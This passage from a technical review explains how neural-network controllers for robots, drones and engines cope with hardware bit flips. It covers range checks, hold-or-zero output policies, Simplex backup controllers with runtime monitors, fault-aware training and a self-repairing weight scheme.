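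The *CREATE* experiments used a simulated agent in the video game Minecraft. A large language model, the planner, splits a task such as making a stone pickaxe into subtasks, and a much smaller network, the controller, chooses each action. Xie and colleagues flipped random bits in the results of the two networks' calculations.

| Network | Error rate at which success fell sharply without protection | Effect of zeroing out-of-range sums |
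| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | About 2 in 100 million bits | At 1 in 100,000 bits, success on two tasks rose from 0% to 85% and 83% |
| Controller | About 1 in 10,000 bits | At 5 in 1,000 bits, success on the same tasks rose by up to 73 and 48 percentage points |

The controller tolerated about 5,000 times as many errors as the planner, partly because it chooses a new action at every step and can correct a bad one at the next. The planner's subtask stays in force until the agent finishes it or 600 steps have passed, so a bad plan acts like a corrupted command held for hundreds of samples. The controller's errors did little harm while the agent wandered in search of trees but could ruin the attempt once it was chopping one.

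The language model has a few unusually large internal values, which widen the normal range and let sizeable errors through. Xie and colleagues therefore multiplied some of its weights by a fixed matrix beforehand, which spreads the large values over many positions without changing the network's answer, so the limits can be tighter. In simulations of the chip at a low supply voltage, unprotected agents almost always failed. Zeroing alone restored 71% of the normal success rate on average over eight tasks, and zeroing with the altered weights restored 97%.

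The extra circuits take up less than 0.1% of the chip's area, so the check is small enough for almost any controller with its own accelerator. But the errors in these tests came from running the chip at low voltage, which corrupts results continually, and Xie and colleagues assumed that error correction protects the memory. They did not test what happens after a particle changes a stored weight.

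Wan and colleagues flipped stored weights in their robot and drone simulations. Their check allows values up to 10% beyond the recorded range, skips any operation that uses a flagged value, and raises an alarm. It doubled the robot's success rate, made the drone's flights 39% longer, and added less than 3% to the running time. The margin matters for controllers because an emergency manoeuvre may produce values outside the recorded range, and without the margin the check would then spoil a correct command.

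### What to send after each kind of fault

Range checks miss some errors, so the designer still needs a policy for the command itself. That policy should depend mainly on how long the error lasts. The choices in the table below are inferred from that principle, and no experiment appears to have tested them on a learned controller.

| Where the flip lands | What can detect it | What the actuator receives | What ends the outage |
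| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate value | Two runs of the network disagree | The result of another run, or the last valid command for one sample | The next sample |
| Weight | A checksum fails | The last valid command for a few samples, then a backup's command or a safe value | Reloading the weights |
| Hidden state | Two stored copies disagree | A command computed from a saved copy | Restoring the copy, or a reset |
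| Accelerator's control logic | A watchdog or an implausible result | A backup's command or a safe value | Resetting or reloading the accelerator |

Recomputing is best for an intermediate value if there is time. If the network takes 4 milliseconds of a 15.4-millisecond sample, it can run twice and then a third time if the first two results disagree. If it takes 7 milliseconds, a third run would finish too late, so the controller should hold its last command for one sample when the first two results disagree.

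A hold after a weight flip cannot end with a new result from the same uncorrected network, because the network will keep making the same error. Reloading a million 8-bit weights from storage that delivers 100 megabytes a second takes 10 milliseconds, less than one sample of the throttle controller. Reloading seven billion takes 70 seconds, and few plants can tolerate a frozen command for that long. Detection is also slower in the large network, where reading seven gigabytes for a checksum takes 0.7 seconds at 10 gigabytes a second, or about 45 throttle samples. The controller must therefore hold a command computed before the last successful check.

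A corrupted hidden state is like a corrupted integrator. If the network keeps 90% of a hidden value at each sample, as in the earlier example, resetting the value to zero leaves an error that takes 22 samples to fall to a tenth. Restoring a copy saved just before the flip corrects the value immediately. Doing nothing is risky because a value that the flip changed to 10³⁸ would take about 830 samples, or 13 seconds, to fade to 1. Some recurrent networks squash their hidden values into a fixed range, which limits this error.

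### Zero and hold for a learned command

Designers also need to check what a zero output means. If a network's output runs from −1 to 1 and represents a throttle angle between 0 and 70 degrees, zero means 35 degrees. If it represents a robot's speed, zero means standing still. The drone network that Wan and colleagues tested chose among 25 numbered actions, so action 0 would be whichever one the programmer listed first. The effect of holding also depends on what the output represents. Repeating a position command keeps a robot arm where it is, but repeating a speed command keeps it moving.

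No published study appears to compare zeroing and holding commands in a learned controller with bit flips. The closest is *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020), which studies how few of its own decisions a trained game-playing program needs when a default action replaces the rest. Repeating the previous action was generally a better default than choosing one at random, although the difference was small in many games and the random action did better in some. This supports holding the last command over sending an arbitrary one, but the study did not test a zero action or hardware faults.

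The rule for one lost command in an ordinary loop should also apply to learned controllers, since the plant's response does not depend on how the controller computed the command. Holding is better than zeroing if the correct command shrinks by less than half from one sample to the next. But learned controllers are often slow, so a held command becomes outdated after fewer samples. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and gets ten commands a second travels half a metre over five held commands without reacting to an obstacle. A wheeled robot can usually stop safely, so zero speed is better after the first sample or two.

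### A simpler controller as a backup

Neither a zero nor a held command responds to the plant, so a long outage calls for another controller. The obvious candidate is a second copy of the same network. It would help against particles, which rarely hit both copies, but as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, identical copies share their design errors, which are common in learned components. Engineers therefore often use a design called the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. It has three parts:

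- a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, that nobody has fully verified
- a simple controller that engineers have verified
- a monitor that decides which of the two drives the actuator

In work on aircraft and spacecraft, the same pattern is called runtime assurance. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the simple controller only has to keep the plant safe, not do everything the network does.

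Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two such systems in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. One keeps a Furuta pendulum upright with a network of 769 weights and constants that sends a command every 4 milliseconds. The network runs under Linux, while the monitor and the simple controller run under a separate real-time operating system on the same chip. A supervising program isolates the two operating systems from each other.

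The monitor's switching rule uses a single number. Let x be the list of the pendulum's two angles and two speeds, measured from the upright position, and let P be a fixed matrix. The monitor computes

xᵀ·P·x

which is 0 when the pendulum stands still and upright and grows as it strays. Nesti and colleagues chose P so that the simple controller can recover the pendulum from any state where the number is below 1. When it reaches 1, the monitor hands control to the simple controller, and the network gets it back only when the number has dropped below 0.1. Without this gap, the two controllers might alternate rapidly. The monitor also switches if the network's side has not delivered a fresh command.

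In the test shown in detail, a strong push drove the pendulum towards falling while the network was in control. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which brought the pendulum back, and the network then resumed control. Computing the switching number took less than half a microsecond. The round trip through the network took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available, so this system could not run its network twice to catch a bit flip.

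The other system is a wheeled robot that drives along a corridor at up to 1 metre per second. Its monitor uses only distances from a laser scanner. As an obstacle gets closer, the monitor limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops the robot until a person allows it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the robot, the stop came within one 100-millisecond cycle. In another run, Nesti and colleagues doubled the network's output to imitate an attack. The robot weaved and the monitor repeatedly cut its speed, but the robot reached the end of the corridor without a collision. A bit flip in the number that scales the output could cause the same doubling.

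They did not inject bit flips, though, and they reported individual runs rather than failure rates. The design still suits bit flips well, because the monitor checks the plant and does not need to detect the flip itself. The wrong throttle angle of 3.5 degrees that passed the range check would slow the engine, and a monitor on engine speed would eventually detect the drop.

A wrong command can do damage before the fallback takes over. Nesti and colleagues say that a strict guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state, because one bad command could push the plant from a safe state to an unrecoverable one. They left out this prediction to save time, and the problem never occurred in their tests. A bit flip makes the problem more likely because it can produce a full-force command at any moment.

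The earlier plant whose deviation grows by 20% per sample shows how much margin the monitor needs. Its actuator can push with at most 0.5, so no controller can bring it back from a deviation beyond 2.5. Suppose a flip makes the network push at full force in the wrong direction.

| Wrong commands before the switch takes effect | Largest deviation at which the network may still be in control |
| --- | --- |
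| 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.39 |
| 4 | None |

After four wrong commands, even a plant that starts exactly on target cannot be recovered. The monitor must therefore run in every sample, and a designer who wants a safety margin must restrict the network to a smaller region than it could normally use.

Under the rule in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a monitor returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable. If a flipped weight caused the fallback, the network would push the plant away from that state again, and the two controllers could alternate indefinitely. The monitor should require the weights to be reloaded, or at least to pass a checksum, before switching back.

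The backup can also fail together with the network. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum controller, the two share one chip. When Memon and colleagues tested a chip from the same family with protons, some failures needed a reboot or a power cycle, which would also have stopped a backup on that chip. A plant without a safe rest state needs its backup on separate hardware.

### Training a network to tolerate flips

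Another approach, called error-aware or fault-aware training, flips bits while the network learns so that it works well enough with wrong weights and seldom needs a replacement command.

In *BERRY*, Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to fly a drone to a destination without hitting anything. Each training step computes one weight update using the correct weights and another using weights with random bits flipped, then applies both, so the network learns weights that work in either condition. The table gives its success rate in simulated flights, averaged over 500 error patterns.

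| Share of bits that are wrong | Ordinary training | Error-aware training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 33% | 74.8% |

The training does not worsen normal flight and helps a great deal when many bits are wrong. But error rates that high come from running memory at low voltage, and upsets are far rarer. Even at the solar-storm rate for aircraft memory, this network would take more than a year and a half to accumulate about 900 flips, or 0.01% of its bits. A controller that reloads its weights at every start would never come close to the error rates at which the training makes a visible difference.

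*Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* applies fault-aware training to radiation-induced bit flips in two image-recognition networks with 8-bit weights. When a loss of one percentage point in accuracy was allowed, one specially trained network tolerated over 50% more flips and the other three times as many. Flips in the 32-bit accumulators and constants, the most vulnerable parts, made training unstable, so Vinck and colleagues left those flips out. They assumed that the hardware protects these parts and that the control logic has its own protection.

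### A network that repairs its own weights

Ma and Bloom's network, published in October 2026, corrects flipped weights while it runs and needs no spare copy of them. During training, a penalty pushes each row of weights towards a smooth pattern, made by adding up 32 fixed cosine waves. A flipped weight then stands out from its neighbours. The repair works as follows:

1. The program fits the cosine waves to the row, including any corrupted weights.
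2. It scores each weight by its distance from the fit, squared and divided by the square of the largest weight in the row.
3. If a score is high and clearly above the row's average, the program removes the weights with high scores and fits the waves again to the rest.
4. It replaces the removed weights with values from the new fit.

The same procedure then checks the layer's intermediate values, so it can catch some errors that the weight check misses.

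Suppose part of a row reads 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.56, 0.58, and the chip stores these as the integers 50 to 58. A flip in the top bit of the middle weight changes it to −0.74. If the fit is good, the score is about 3, above the repair threshold of 0.35, and the program restores a value near 0.54. If the next bit flips instead, the weight becomes 1.18. Its score is 0.29, so the program leaves it almost unchanged.

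In Ma and Bloom's measurements, the weight check responds mainly to flips in the top bit, which cause 55.5% of the total damage from single flips. Flips in the next bit cause 31.6%, and the check almost never catches them. A lower threshold would catch more of these flips, but the program would also wrongly change more healthy weights, and overall performance would get worse. The program does not repair the first layer's weights because that layer's rows are too short for an error to stand out.

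The six test networks predict numbers, as a controller does. The next table gives, for three of these networks, the share of weight bits that had to flip before the prediction error rose by 5%.

| Prediction | No protection | Error-correcting memory | Self-repairing network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat limit of a reactor's cooling tubes | 0.063% | 0.19% | 0.22% |
| Remaining life of a jet engine | 2.3% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
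| Distance of a galaxy | 0.91% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Across all six, the self-repairing network could typically go about twice as long between reloads as an unprotected one, while error-correcting memory extended the interval by a factor of 1.6. Ma and Bloom assumed that a third of particles flip several neighbouring bits at once. When only a tenth did, error-correcting memory was better. Even under their assumption, error-correcting memory had the smaller error while flips were still few, as is normal for a controller that reloads its weights regularly.

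The repair method also makes the network less accurate and slower when nothing is wrong. The special training raised the prediction error by 0.3% in a typical case but by 11.8% for the reactor network, which therefore started out less accurate than an unprotected network whose error had already risen by 5%. For a controller that handles one measurement at a time, the calculations take about 2.5 times as long, assuming the weights are repaired only once every 256 runs. Ma and Bloom did not test repeated repairs of this kind or connect the network to a plant.

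They also calculate where the method is worth using. An aircraft's memory has so few bit flips in 10,000 hours of normal flight that even an unprotected network would not get noticeably worse, so they conclude that the method is unnecessary there. In low orbit, the unprotected reactor network would reach its 5% limit after about 1.7 years.

Tolerant and self-repairing networks can hide faults. A network that flies almost as well with 900 wrong bits gives the designer no sign that anything needs reloading, and the output policy still treats its command as valid. Ma and Bloom's program flags the rows it repairs, but it also flags about 9% of fault-free rows, so a single flag is weak evidence of a fault. A designer could count the flags and trigger a reload when the count rises well above its usual level, but a checksum on the stored weights would catch the first flip.
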